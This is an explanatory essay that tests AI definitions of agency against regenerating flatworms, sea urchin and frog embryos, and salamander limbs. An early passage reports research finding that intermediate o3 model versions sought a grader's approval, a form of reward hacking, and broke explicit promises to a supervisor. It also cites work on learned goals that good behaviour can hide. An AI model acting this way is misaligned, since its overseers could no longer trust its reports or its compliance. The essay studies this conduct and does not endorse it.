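# Do Definitions of Agency Used for AI Correctly Classify Regenerating Tissues and Embryos?

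## Why test definitions of agency on embryos and flatworms?

A planarian is a small freshwater flatworm with a simple brain, two eyes, a branched gut and a muscular body wall. Biologists study it mainly because it can rebuild its whole body from a piece. If an experimenter cuts off the head and tail, the remaining trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the rear within one to two weeks, and then the growth stops. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* (Lobo, Beane and Levin, 2012), a review for engineers and computer scientists, cites successful regrowth from pieces as small as 1/279th of a worm and from fragments of about 10,000 cells. The new animal is smaller than the old one, and its organs are in proportion to its size.

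Biologists use the term target morphology for the body form at which growth and remodelling normally stop. What makes cells stop at that form is still poorly understood, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* ranks this as the most important of the field's neglected questions. The same question applies to embryos and regenerating salamander limbs, which reach a particular form from more than one starting point, although nobody wrote that form down as an instruction.

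Regenerating tissues seem to have a goal. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about a particular outcome. Agency is the property of acting for goals. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several definitions of both, with different criteria for what qualifies.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

An explicit objective is a goal written into a system in a form that a person can read. The usual examples, from machine learning, are loss functions, which score a model's errors, and reward functions, which score its actions. Programmers write such a function into the training process, which adjusts the model until it scores well. The finished model need not contain the function or anything that a person could recognise as a goal.

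This gap is a central concern of alignment research, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to red things, and it behaves the same way in training in either case. Researchers can tell which it learned only by testing it in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

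A more recent, real case comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run without safety training. The researchers asked whether the model pursued the task its developers intended or the approval of the grader, the automated process that scored its outputs. Both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Nobody had programmed the model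 to seek the grader's approval. The size of the effect varied between tests, so the result supports a growing tendency in some settings rather than a single fixed aim.

A definition of agency that helped us find such goals would be useful, particularly if we could apply it before running a system. Filan (2018) points out in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that one reason to want a definition is to avoid running a dangerous system to learn what it does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, find no established way of attributing goals to AI agents and give two reasons why observing behaviour may not be enough. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, even if it has the goal, and a system with an unwanted goal may behave well while good behaviour serves that goal.

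Flatworms and embryos are reasonable test cases for these definitions. They contain no explicit objective that anyone has managed to read. Biologists have cut, grafted and drugged them for more than a century and have recorded in detail how they respond. They also differ from the robots, computer programs and mice in grid mazes that the definitions' designers mostly had in mind, so a definition is less likely to succeed merely because it was fitted to the example. However, the parallel between natural selection and a training run is loose, and Hubinger and colleagues, who use it, warn that it will not survive intense scrutiny.

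### Three families of definition

Behavioural definitions classify a system only by what it does from different starting points and after disturbances. They go back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of self-regulation in machines and animals. In a recent version, *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

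A second family of definitions starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett proposed that a system has goals and beliefs to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps to predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this as how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

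Causal-model definitions classify a system by what it would do if the world worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that maps what it senses to what it does, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

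Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter test that belongs to none of these families. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an objective it explicitly represents. They hold that most organisms, including plants, are not "trying" to achieve anything and only follow heuristics that evolution selected. The test is clear in principle but hard to apply to a flatworm, because one must first find such an objective or show that there is none.

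### How a flatworm rebuilds itself

Most cells in an adult animal have a fixed specialty, such as muscle or nerve, but stem cells can still divide and produce specialised cells. A planarian's stem cells, called neoblasts, make up between a fifth and a third of its cells. They are the only cells in the worm that divide, apart from those that produce eggs and sperm. Transplanting a single neoblast can restore regeneration in a worm whose own neoblasts were killed by radiation.

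Regeneration is the replacement of lost body parts, and morphogenesis is the process by which cells shape a body or organ. According to Lobo and colleagues, muscle contraction helps close a planarian's wound within 45 minutes. Neoblasts throughout the body begin to divide within about six hours. If the worm has lost tissue, they also migrate to the wound, where a mass of new cells called the blastema becomes visible after two to three days. Over the next one to two weeks, new organs form, and the surviving organs shrink to fit the smaller body as many old cells die.

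All of this requires communication between cells. Some of it is chemical, with one cell releasing a molecule and another responding to it. Channels called gap junctions also join neighbouring cells and let ions (electrically charged atoms) and small molecules pass directly between them. Every cell moves ions across its membrane and so maintains a membrane voltage, a difference in electrical potential between its inside and its outside. The pattern of these voltages across a tissue is called its bioelectric pattern. Such signals affect body shape. When experimenters block the gap junctions of a flatworm trunk fragment with the chemical octanol, the fragment can grow a head at both ends. Experimental interventions such as cuts, transplants and drugs are called perturbations.

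Recent work casts doubt on the idea that a regenerating flatworm detects which part is missing and makes cells specifically to replace it. Pellegrini and Reddien (2026), in *Lack of specificity of planarian progenitor responses to injury in regeneration*, wounded worms near the brain without removing any of it, labelled the dividing stem cells, and counted how many of their descendants ended up in the brain. The number rose. Removing the pharynx, the worm's feeding tube, also added new neurons to the intact nerve cords, while cutting a nerve cord had no significant effect. They conclude that the stem-cell response does not depend on which tissue was lost. In their account, an injury speeds up cell production in a whole region, and position signals already in the body determine roughly which types of cell that region makes. They allow that some tissues may have an additional mechanism for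 detecting loss.

At least part of a flatworm's regeneration seems to work without comparing the worm's present body with a correct one, although from the outside the worm appears to make that comparison and correct the difference. This mismatch matters for any definition of agency.

### What counts as a correct verdict

Judging whether a definition classifies a tissue correctly seems to require already knowing whether the tissue is an agent, and there is no agreement on that. Michael Levin, the Tufts University biologist who co-wrote the 2012 planarian review, attributes goals and problem-solving to groups of cells. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* describes a growing body of researchers who share his approach. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) respond in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that biologists have explained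 planarians and regenerating tissues mechanistically, without appealing to intention. Flint takes a middle position on a similar case, classifying a growing tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent.

Much of this dispute is about whether a mechanistic explanation rules out a goal, and it probably does not. Filan replied to a reader who thought that agency disappears once one understands the mechanism. He pointed out that an optimisation algorithm is still an optimisation algorithm even when he understands it completely. But having a mechanism does not show that a system has a goal either, so the disagreement about tissues remains. Even without knowing the correct classifications, one can judge a definition by three standards.

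**A definition should get the clear cases right.** Filan argues from such cases. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and a person without a working liver would soon earn no money, but it would be absurd to say that the cap is trying to retain water or that the liver is trying to raise its owner's income. A definition that implies either is flawed, and there is little reason to trust how it classifies a flatworm.

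**The definition's verdict predicts behaviour under new perturbations.** If a system aims at an outcome, we should expect it to keep reaching that outcome, within the limits of its abilities, under untested conditions. Højmark and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but had learned to run to the right. An observer who thought it wanted the coin would have predicted its behaviour correctly on every training level, but not once the coin was moved. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure is vulnerable to this problem, because it scores behaviour only in the situations the system meets. The corresponding test for a flatworm is a cut, graft or drug that was not used to reach the verdict.

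A definition of agency should not give verdicts that change with arbitrary modelling choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no definition can fully meet this demand. To call a system an agent, someone must first decide where its boundary lies, which causal variables to include, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. The verdict depends on these decisions. Under some of them, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of 20°. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system.

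A definition of agency can depend on a frame of reference and still be useful. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and it remains useful because physicists have rules for converting between frames. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve to select a frame, and a choice made for such a reason is not arbitrary. A definition would be flawed if its classification of a system changed when a modeller changed something irrelevant to the question, such as recording a worm's form as a list of cell positions instead of a count of heads and tails.

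### Four comparison cases

Four simpler systems help in applying these standards. One is a ball rolling into a bowl. It ends at the bottom wherever on the side it starts, and it returns there after a push. Flint accepts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, but a weak one, because a barrier in its path would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Few people would say that the ball has a goal, so it is useful for testing how broad a definition is.

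Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No other shape would reduce the flow of water more, but the fit is an accident, and the rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider. The example is a test for definitions that infer a goal from a good result.

The thermostat is a borderline case. If someone replaces its heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the device on whenever the room is cold, so it is not an agent by the causal definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. A creation process is whatever produced a system's policy, such as a designer, a training run or natural selection.

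The same reasoning applies to a trained policy whose weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, have been permanently fixed. Such a policy can be very skilful, but it generally will not adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the training process as an agent and most of the policies it produces as non-agents. This result is awkward for anyone who wants to know the finished system's goals. The flatworm raises a similar difficulty, because natural selection shaped the rules its cells follow long before anyone cut the animal in two.

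## How reliably do embryos and tissues reach the same form from different starting points?

Embryos and regenerating tissues often reach their normal form after an experimenter has cut, rearranged or drugged them. How often this happens depends on the species, the injury and the conditions in which they recover.

Removing or moving cells changes a tissue's starting state but not the effects of what the remaining cells do. Other perturbations change those effects, for example by making each cell division add twice as much tissue. For the thermostat, a cold morning changes the starting state, while replacing the heater with a cooler changes the effects of its actions. Only this second kind of perturbation directly tests whether a system meets the causal definition. Recovery from a changed starting state is weaker evidence of agency, since the ball in the bowl recovers too.

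### Driesch's half-embryos

In 1888 the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux pierced one of the two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle. The other cell developed into half an embryo. *Experimental Embryology* (1909), an early textbook, describes the pierced cell as at least partially destroyed. Its remains stayed attached to the surviving cell. Roux concluded that each cell of an early embryo can make only its own part of the body.

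Hans Driesch, a younger German zoologist, set out in 1891 to confirm this in sea urchins, whose first two cells separate when shaken. According to Kearl, in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, he shook about 100 embryos at a time for five minutes and separated only about ten cells each time. He collected about 50, of which 30 survived the first few divisions. Each at first divided as though its partner were still attached, producing an open hemisphere of cells, and Driesch expected half-embryos. But by the next morning the hemispheres had closed into small swimming balls, which formed complete guts and then became small larvae of normal shape.

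This perturbation changed the starting state. Half of the embryo was missing, but the remaining cells could divide and move as usual. Driesch also changed the starting state when he squeezed sea urchin eggs between glass plates. The eight cells that normally form two rings of four instead lay in a flat sheet, but the embryos still became normal larvae.

Later work on frogs explained why Roux had seen something different. The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan killed one of the first two cells, as Roux had. He got half-embryos from eggs he left undisturbed and whole embryos from eggs he turned over, which let the contents of the living cell rearrange. Kearl adds that Jesse McClendon repeated Driesch's result in frogs in 1910.

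Thirty surviving cells is a small sample, but a later study supports the finding. Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, repeated the experiment in a Japanese sea urchin, and over 90% of their untreated half-embryos closed into a sphere. The half-embryos first spread into a flat plate and then curled into a cup, shapes that intact embryos never have. When the cup closed, the front end of the embryo met the rear end, but six hours later the two ends were at opposite poles again. In 79% of half-embryos, cells dyed at the original front end ended up in the side of the body, so a new front had formed somewhere else. Half-embryos of another sea urchin species form a sphere without first becoming a plate or a cup.

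Suzuki and colleagues also tried perturbations that changed the effects of the cells' actions. Cells change shape by assembling and contracting filaments of the protein actin. When a drug blocked actin assembly, every half-embryo stopped at the cup stage. Reducing a protein that helps to seal neighbouring cells together cut the share that formed spheres from 82% to 8%. No other process closed the cup in time. The actin drug arguably prevents the cells from acting at all, if "action" means the contraction rather than the chemical signal that normally triggers it. On either reading, half-embryos usually formed spheres despite losing half their cells, but rarely or never did so when one of these mechanisms was also disrupted.

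### The vitalist conclusion

Driesch came to believe that no physical mechanism could explain his results. He pointed out that almost any piece of an early sea urchin embryo, large or small, can develop into a whole animal. If a machine inside the embryo produced the body, he argued, each of these pieces would have to contain the complete machine, even though the pieces overlap. But a machine stops working when someone removes or rearranges its parts. Driesch therefore proposed that a non-physical factor directs development. He called it entelechy, a term borrowed from Aristotle. The view that living things depend on such a factor is called vitalism.

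The argument fails because it covers only machines in which each part has a fixed place and job. Cells could instead all carry the same rules and behave differently depending on the signals they receive. Any large enough group of cells could then rebuild the pattern, and no piece would need to contain a plan of the whole.

Biologists have since found parts of such a mechanism. In the half-embryos that Suzuki and colleagues studied, contact between the two ends triggers a chemical signal called Wnt near the rear. Wnt makes nearby cells lose their identity as the front end, which then re-forms further away. The ends separated in all 16 untreated half-embryos, but were still side by side in 7 of 16 treated with a drug that partly blocks Wnt. *Optimized protocols for generating half-sized embryos from separated first two blastomeres* (Orlov, Timoshina and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism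 for adjusting proportions. The activity of some genes depends on the embryo's size, and the enzymes they produce alter how far certain signals spread.

### Twins from divided amphibian embryos

Orlov and colleagues also provide some of the clearest figures on how often half-embryos fail to develop normally. They tried to separate the first two cells of 122 African clawed frog embryos and succeeded with 80, which gave 160 half-embryos. Of these, 120 reached the neurula stage, when the nervous system begins to form, and 60 became swimming tadpoles. Only 14 of the tadpoles were well proportioned, fewer than one in ten of the 160 half-embryos.

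Two older published methods produced no half-sized embryos in the same laboratory. One failed to separate the cells in all 121 attempts, and the other gave 164 half-embryos, all of which fell apart. Orlov and colleagues do not dispute the earlier findings and say they may have lacked the skill the older methods require. Their method worked because they placed each cell in a rounded, close-fitting gel well, which replaced the membrane that normally surrounds the egg. On a flat surface, the cells spread out and usually died or developed abnormally, so a half-embryo's ability to become a whole frog depends partly on its container.

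*Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) describes groups of cells as able to "reliably navigate to a correct target morphology" despite perturbations or changed starting positions. "Reliably" is too strong for frogs divided at the two-cell stage. Sea urchins do better, with between 60% and 90% of the separated cells in Orlov and colleagues' experiments reaching at least the stage at which the gut forms. About 10–20% of the embryos were abnormal, which the researchers attribute mainly to mechanical stress during separation. If they are right, damage to the cells caused some of the failures, and the success rate understates how often undamaged half-embryos would develop successfully.

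The position of the cut matters as well. Around 1900 the German embryologist Hans Spemann divided newt eggs by tightening a loop of hair around them. When each half contained part of a region called the grey crescent, the egg produced twins. When only one half contained it, the other half became a shapeless mass of belly tissue.

The same principle may explain why dividing an embryo after the four-cell stage produces twins in some cases but not others. *The transcription factor Pitx2 positions the embryonic axis and regulates twinning* states that separating cells after this stage does not produce twins in most invertebrates, fish and amphibians, because substances that each embryo needs have by then passed into different cells. *Experimental duplication of bilaterian body axes in spider embryos* describes experiments in which other researchers cut frog embryos of about 4,000 cells into left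 and right halves, which could become complete twins. A cut down the middle leaves each half with cells from both the back and the belly side, whereas a single cell taken from an older embryo has only part of what it needs.

In mammals, the early results are good but cover less of development. *Developmental capacity is unevenly distributed among single blastomeres* reports that 40 of 45 pairs of separated mouse cells reached the early blastocyst, a hollow ball that forms before the embryo implants in the womb, compared with 54 of 56 intact embryos. The separation procedure burst cells at a rate of 49%, and a blastocyst is still far from a finished body.

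### Limbs that stop growing

If a salamander loses a hand at the wrist, it regrows a hand. If it loses the arm above the elbow, it regrows the rest of the upper arm, the elbow, the forearm and the hand. From either starting point, growth slows and stops when the limb is complete. In *Forelimb regeneration from different levels of amputation in the newt*, Iten and Bryant (1973) found that limbs cut closer to the body grew back faster, so they passed through the stages of regrowth in about the same time as limbs with less to replace.

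Limb regrowth has well-known limits. A stump without nerves heals over but does not regrow a limb. Regrowth also fails if a surgeon closes the wound with mature skin, because the thin wound covering that normally supports regrowth cannot form. Axolotls, the salamanders most common in laboratories, produce more and more defective limbs after repeated amputations.

Grafting experiments suggest that a limb's final size is set largely by the limb itself. *Growth and size control during development* (Vollmer, Casares and Iber, 2017) describes a 1931 experiment in which Twitty and Schwind exchanged limb tissue between embryos of two salamander species, one of which grows to about 1.8 times the size of the other. They fed all the animals as much as they would eat, and each grafted limb grew to about the size it would have reached on its original owner. Similarly, when researchers implanted several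 fetal thymus glands in one mouse, each grew to full size. Not every organ grows this way. Implanted fetal spleens stayed small, and together they weighed about as much as one normal spleen.

Extra time does not make an organ overshoot its normal size either. A fruit fly's wing develops from the wing disc, a pouch of tissue in the larva. Vollmer and colleagues describe larvae with a mutation that slowed their growth, although their wing discs grew at the normal rate. The discs had about 20 extra hours to grow, enough in principle to quadruple in size, but they stopped at the normal size.

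### Newts with larger cells

The experiments of Gerhard Fankhauser, an embryologist who worked on newts and salamanders from the 1930s, come closest to changing the effects of cells' actions without causing damage. Most animals' cells have two sets of chromosomes, but newts can also develop with one, three, four or five, either by chance or after experimental treatment of the egg. Cells with more chromosomes are larger, so each division adds more tissue. If these cells divided the usual number of times, the newt would be too big. According to Vollmer and colleagues, the embryos are nevertheless about the same size because they contain fewer cells.

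Kidney tubules are the best-known example. *What determines cell size?* describes cross-sections in which five or six cells surround the tubule's channel in a newt with the usual two chromosome sets. In a newt with five sets, two flattened cells curve around a channel of similar diameter. BioNumbers' *Ratio between cell number in tetraploid and cell number in diploid salamander* reports that salamanders with four sets have organs of normal size containing half as many cells, each twice as large.

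This perturbation belongs with changes in what the cells' actions achieve because it alters the result of every later division, though it could also be called a changed starting state, since it is present from the start of development. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) treats the ability to build a structure despite changes in cell number or starting position as a form of problem-solving. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* suggests that chemical signals spread a fixed distance through a tissue, whatever the size of its cells. A simpler explanation would be that cells divide until they fill that distance, so larger cells divide fewer times. The larger cells would then behave differently while following the same rule, whereas the causal definition requires the rule itself to change.

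Experiments on fruit flies separate size from cell number more directly. Vollmer and colleagues report that wings still reached normal size when researchers blocked cell division late in wing development, or sped it up and slowed it down so that cell numbers varied four- to fivefold. These treatments also interfere with cell division itself, so they are a less clear example than the newts. Fields and Levin discuss another possible case, flatworms that regrow heads in the barium solution that destroyed their original ones.

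Compensation can be incomplete. One salamander with a single chromosome set survived almost to the end of metamorphosis. Its organs contained more cells than normal, but most of the organs were still too small. Nematode worms are an exception to Fankhauser's pattern because their cells follow a fixed sequence of divisions. *What determines cell size?* reports that when radiation completely blocked cell division in wheat seedlings, the first leaves had the correct shape but were only about 15% as long as normal leaves after ten days.

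A normal shape may also hide changes in function. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, gave clawed frogs a third set of chromosomes by chilling the eggs soon after fertilisation. The tadpoles' nerve cells had about 1.5 times the normal volume, and their brains contained about two-thirds the usual number of cells. The brains had normal proportions and were only slightly larger than usual. Judged by brain shape alone, compensation would have seemed almost complete, but the tadpoles swam faster than their siblings when startled and slower afterwards.

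### Tadpoles with displaced faces

Experiments that displace organs test whether a tissue can rearrange parts that are all present, whereas removing cells tests whether it can replace missing ones. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized shape and location of perturbed craniofacial structures in the Xenopus tadpole*, disrupted the development of the face in frog embryos and followed the deformed tadpoles for several months. They marked matching points on the facial structures and compared the shapes statistically with those of normal tadpoles. The jaws and the branchial arches, which support the gills, became more normal in shape and position.

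The deformed structures got there by moving along the length and width of the head in ways that differed significantly from normal development. If each structure had followed its usual path, a jaw that started out of place would have ended out of place. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin suggest that the structures measure their position relative to neighbouring organs and adjust it.

The measurements are better evidence that the tissues correct their form than that they have a mechanism for measuring it. The perturbation changed the starting state, which could explain the unusual paths by itself, just as a ball released from an unusual point on the side of a bowl takes an unusual path to the bottom. Growing tissues might push and pull a jaw back into place without anything measuring its position.

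Tadpoles also fail to correct some deformities. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared defects caused by thioridazine, which tadpoles can remodel, with defects caused by ivermectin, which are permanent. The permanent defects might be too far from normal to correct, or ivermectin might damage the tissues that do the correcting. Only the first explanation would imply a limit on the starting states from which a tadpole can recover when those tissues are undamaged.

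### Embryos that leave gaps

Biologists call an embryo regulative if the remaining cells make up for lost ones, and mosaic if they do not. Suzuki and colleagues list comb jellies, tusk shells and solitary ascidians as mosaic. Ascidians, or sea squirts, are marine animals with a tadpole-like larva. In many of them, one region of the egg contains substances that cause cells to become muscle. If an experimenter removes the cells that inherit most of this region, the larva lacks most of its tail muscle, and the removed cells still make muscle if kept alive in a dish.

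Two experiments from the 1890s traced missing parts in larvae to the contents of the egg. Driesch and Morgan cut material from the side of comb jelly eggs without touching the nucleus, and the larvae had the same defects as larvae grown from one of the first two cells. Henry Crampton removed a lobe with no nucleus from early mollusc embryos. The larvae lacked mesenchyme, the loose tissue between the outer layer and the gut, but were otherwise complete.

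All of these experiments changed the starting state, as Driesch's did in sea urchins, but the outcome was different, which makes mosaic embryos a useful control. Left alone, an ascidian egg produces a correct larva as dependably as a sea urchin egg does, so a definition based on how regularly undisturbed development succeeds would classify both the same way. Perturbation is needed to show that the sea urchin embryo compensates and the ascidian embryo does not.

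Whole species do not fit neatly into these categories. *Nuclearization of β-catenin in ectodermal precursors confers organizer-like ability to induce endomesoderm* describes sea urchin eggs that experimenters cut across the middle and then fertilised. The lower halves gave nearly normal embryos, while the upper halves became hollow, ciliated balls with no gut. Orlov and colleagues found that quarter-sized sea urchin embryos often develop abnormally. Conversely, adults of the solitary ascidian *Ciona* can regrow a lost siphon and even their brain, although their embryos are largely mosaic. A definition should therefore classify a particular tissue at a particular stage under a particular range of perturbations.

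### Wounds that scar

Most adult mammals close a deep wound with scar tissue instead of rebuilding what was there. Levin (2024), in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, acknowledges that medicine still cannot restore damaged or missing organs and appendages. But even humans can regrow a fingertip if the cut leaves enough of the nail bed, though they cannot regrow a finger cut closer to the hand.

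The clawed frog loses the ability to regrow legs as it grows up. A young tadpole can regrow a developing hind leg, while an adult that loses a leg usually grows a spike of cartilage without joints or toes. The adult stump still produces a good deal of new tissue, but the tissue does not form a leg.

Mammalian skin reliably closes and scars after cuts of many shapes and sizes, much as an embryo reaches the same form from different starting points. Whether a wounded mammal counts as goal-directed therefore depends on which outcome the observer considers, because its tissues show strong goal-directedness towards a closed surface but very little towards a complete limb.

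## Is the target form stored anywhere in the tissue?

A flatworm fragment stops growing once it has a normal body. Its tissue might contain some record of that body and keep growing until it matches the record. Or the signals between its cells might settle into a stable state, which would stop growth without any record of the finished worm.

The choice between these explanations matters for any definition that says a system has a goal only if it represents that goal internally. Hubinger and colleagues propose a strict test that requires both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Other accounts require only the representation. Rajcic and Søgaard mention belief-desire-intention theories, which come from the philosophy of action and hold that an agent's internal states cause its actions.

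### What a representation of a goal must do

Many internal states cause behaviour without representing anything. A crease in a sheet of paper determines where the sheet will fold next time, but few people would say the crease represents the fold. Researchers who probe neural networks for goals have to make the same distinction.

A representation of a goal must meet at least three conditions. It must stand for an outcome that is not yet present. It must guide the system towards that outcome, so that changing the representation changes what the system does. It must also allow for error. Unlike a belief, a goal is not false when it does not match the world; the mismatch counts as an error in the world. If a thermostat is set to 20° and the room is at 15°, the room is too cold relative to the setting, and the thermostat acts to reduce the difference. The setting therefore meets all three conditions.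 To meet them, a tissue would need to store a form that can differ from its present form and act on the difference.

The philosopher Fred Adams, a critic of attempts to find cognition in cells and plants, sets stricter conditions. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, report that he also requires a representation to pick out its object under a particular description. For example, someone can want to meet a particular novelist without wanting to meet their neighbour, even if the two are the same person. If a flatworm fragment has one wound at each end, "grow two heads" and "grow a head at every wound" describe the same result, so meeting Adams's condition would require a fact about which of the two the tissue stores.

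### Worms that keep regrowing two heads

Briefly blocking the gap junctions of a flatworm fragment can produce a worm with a head at each end. In 2010 Michael Levin's laboratory found that these worms regrew both heads when cut again. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues studied this effect in more detail in the species *Dugesia japonica* (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017). They kept nearly 600 trunk fragments in the gap-junction blocker octanol for three days and then in spring water until three weeks after the cut. About 25% grew two heads, 72% looked normal and the remaining 3% had no eyes.

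The researchers then cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms and left the middle pieces in plain water. All 100 regrew two heads. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day and does not alter the worm's genes, so something else must preserve the two-headed form.

Cutting alone does not explain the second heads. *A Novel Biological Activity of Praziquantel Requiring Voltage-Operated Ca2+ Channel β Subunits* reports none among more than 1,000 untreated trunk fragments of the same species. Two-headed worms do occasionally arise without treatment. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* cites an old report of four in a single untreated culture of another species.

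When Durant and colleagues took 155 treated worms that looked normal and cut them in plain water, 23% grew two heads. The researchers had at first assumed that the octanol had failed to affect these worms. A second octanol treatment, given to another group, produced almost the same share, 24.5% of 439. They call the normal-looking worms cryptic because the alteration shows only after a cut, even one made eight weeks later.

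Cryptic worms did not differ from untreated ones in the nerve and head tissue the researchers stained, in the activity of an early head gene and a tail gene, or in the distribution of dividing cells. But a voltage-sensitive dye revealed a difference. In untreated worms, head cells have a smaller voltage across their membranes than tail cells. In the cryptic worms that later grew two heads, the tail cells had a reduced voltage too.

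To test whether the voltage matters, Durant and colleagues used SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and increases the membrane voltage. They cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with the drug, and 34% grew back with one head. The one-headed worms stayed that way through at least four further rounds of cutting, while all 102 controls remained two-headed. In cryptic worms, the same treatment reduced the share that grew two heads to 1%.

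This is good evidence that voltage influences how many heads grow, but weaker evidence about where the change is stored, because the dye shows only about the outermost 50 micrometres of the worm. The voltage measurements also focused on cryptic worms that later grew two heads, so we can't tell from them whether the tails of the other cryptic worms looked different beforehand. We would need to know that before treating the voltage as a record of the outcome.

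### Heads that resemble those of other species

*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues, 2015) describes a related experiment on *Girardia dorotocephala*, a flatworm with a pointed head. The researchers kept more than 243 fragments, cut from just in front of the tail, in octanol for three days and then in water for seven. Some grew the usual pointed head, while others grew heads that were rounded, triangular or thick-necked, like those of three other species. Fragments kept in water throughout always grew pointed heads.

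The researchers marked matching points on each head and calculated the distance between average shapes, ignoring size and rotation. The average thick-necked head was 0.09 from that of *Polycelis felina*, the species it resembled, and 0.40 from that of normal *G. dorotocephala*. That is a close match, but the researchers measured only five thick-necked heads.

The other two resemblances are less convincing. The triangular heads were 0.14 from both real *D. japonica* heads and *G. dorotocephala* heads that had regrown in plain water. The rounded heads were 0.22 from the species they were supposed to resemble and 0.21 from the heads regrown in water. Emmons-Bell and colleagues emphasise the comparison with uncut worms, which makes the resemblance look stronger. Newly regrown heads seem a fairer comparison, since a ten-day-old head may not yet have its final shape.

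The second heads lasted, but the worms remodelled the unusually shaped heads to the normal shape within about 30 days, without being cut again. This looks like error correction, which the third condition for representation requires. But the normal shape could also have returned because normal signalling resumed after the octanol washed out and the worms gradually replaced their old cells.

### The case for a stored voltage pattern

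Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that the flatworm's voltage pattern is a representation. In their view, it indicates how many heads the worm will grow if injured, which can differ from how many it has now. They call the pattern "a stored, decodable representation of a 'correct' planarian" that guides growth and then stops it. They note that a particular voltage leads to a head only because cells respond to it in a particular way, since voltages do not contain the physical forces needed to build one. Similarly, a word has its meaning only because speakers use it that way. They also argue that tissues can develop abnormally by misreading a stored pattern or responding wrongly to other signals.

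Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, explains why this view is useful in practice. An engineer who knows how to alter a thermostat-like system's setpoint, the value it works towards, can change what the system does without knowing how it will reach the new value. Octanol seems to work this way. It does not specify where a brain or an eye should go, yet some treated fragments grow a complete second head.

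However, Durant and colleagues' explanation of the cryptic worms does not require a stored number of heads. They propose that in a normal worm, a signal passes from head to tail through the gap junctions and ensures that a rear wound becomes a tail. When octanol interrupts the signal, the processes that build heads and tails compete at the rear wound, and chance affects whether a head or a tail grows. A newly grown tail has a reduced voltage, which prevents the signal from resuming, so chance also affects the result of the next cut. They call the normal signal a pattern memory, but in their model it works by making one outcome more likely, and a cryptic worm has lost this bias rather than gained a plan for a second head.

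The cryptic worms also fail the test of acting on a difference. If such a worm stored a target of two heads, its one-headed body would not match that target, yet it keeps one head for weeks until someone cuts it. A thermostat set to 20° would start heating a 15° room without waiting for a further disturbance. Chis-Ciure and Levin avoid this problem by saying that the pattern concerns what to grow after an injury. The altered state then resembles the crease in the paper, which also has no effect until the next fold.

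### Position signals in muscle

The rival explanation begins with Wnt, the chemical signal that helps sea urchin half-embryos separate their front and rear ends. Wnt also organises the head-to-tail axis of adult flatworms. Wnt signalling is strongest at the tail and declines towards the head, according to *Antagonistic Self-Organizing Patterning Systems Control Maintenance and Regeneration of the Anteroposterior Axis* (Stückemann, Cleland and colleagues, 2017). Feedback maintains this gradient, and the systems that pattern the head and tail inhibit each other.

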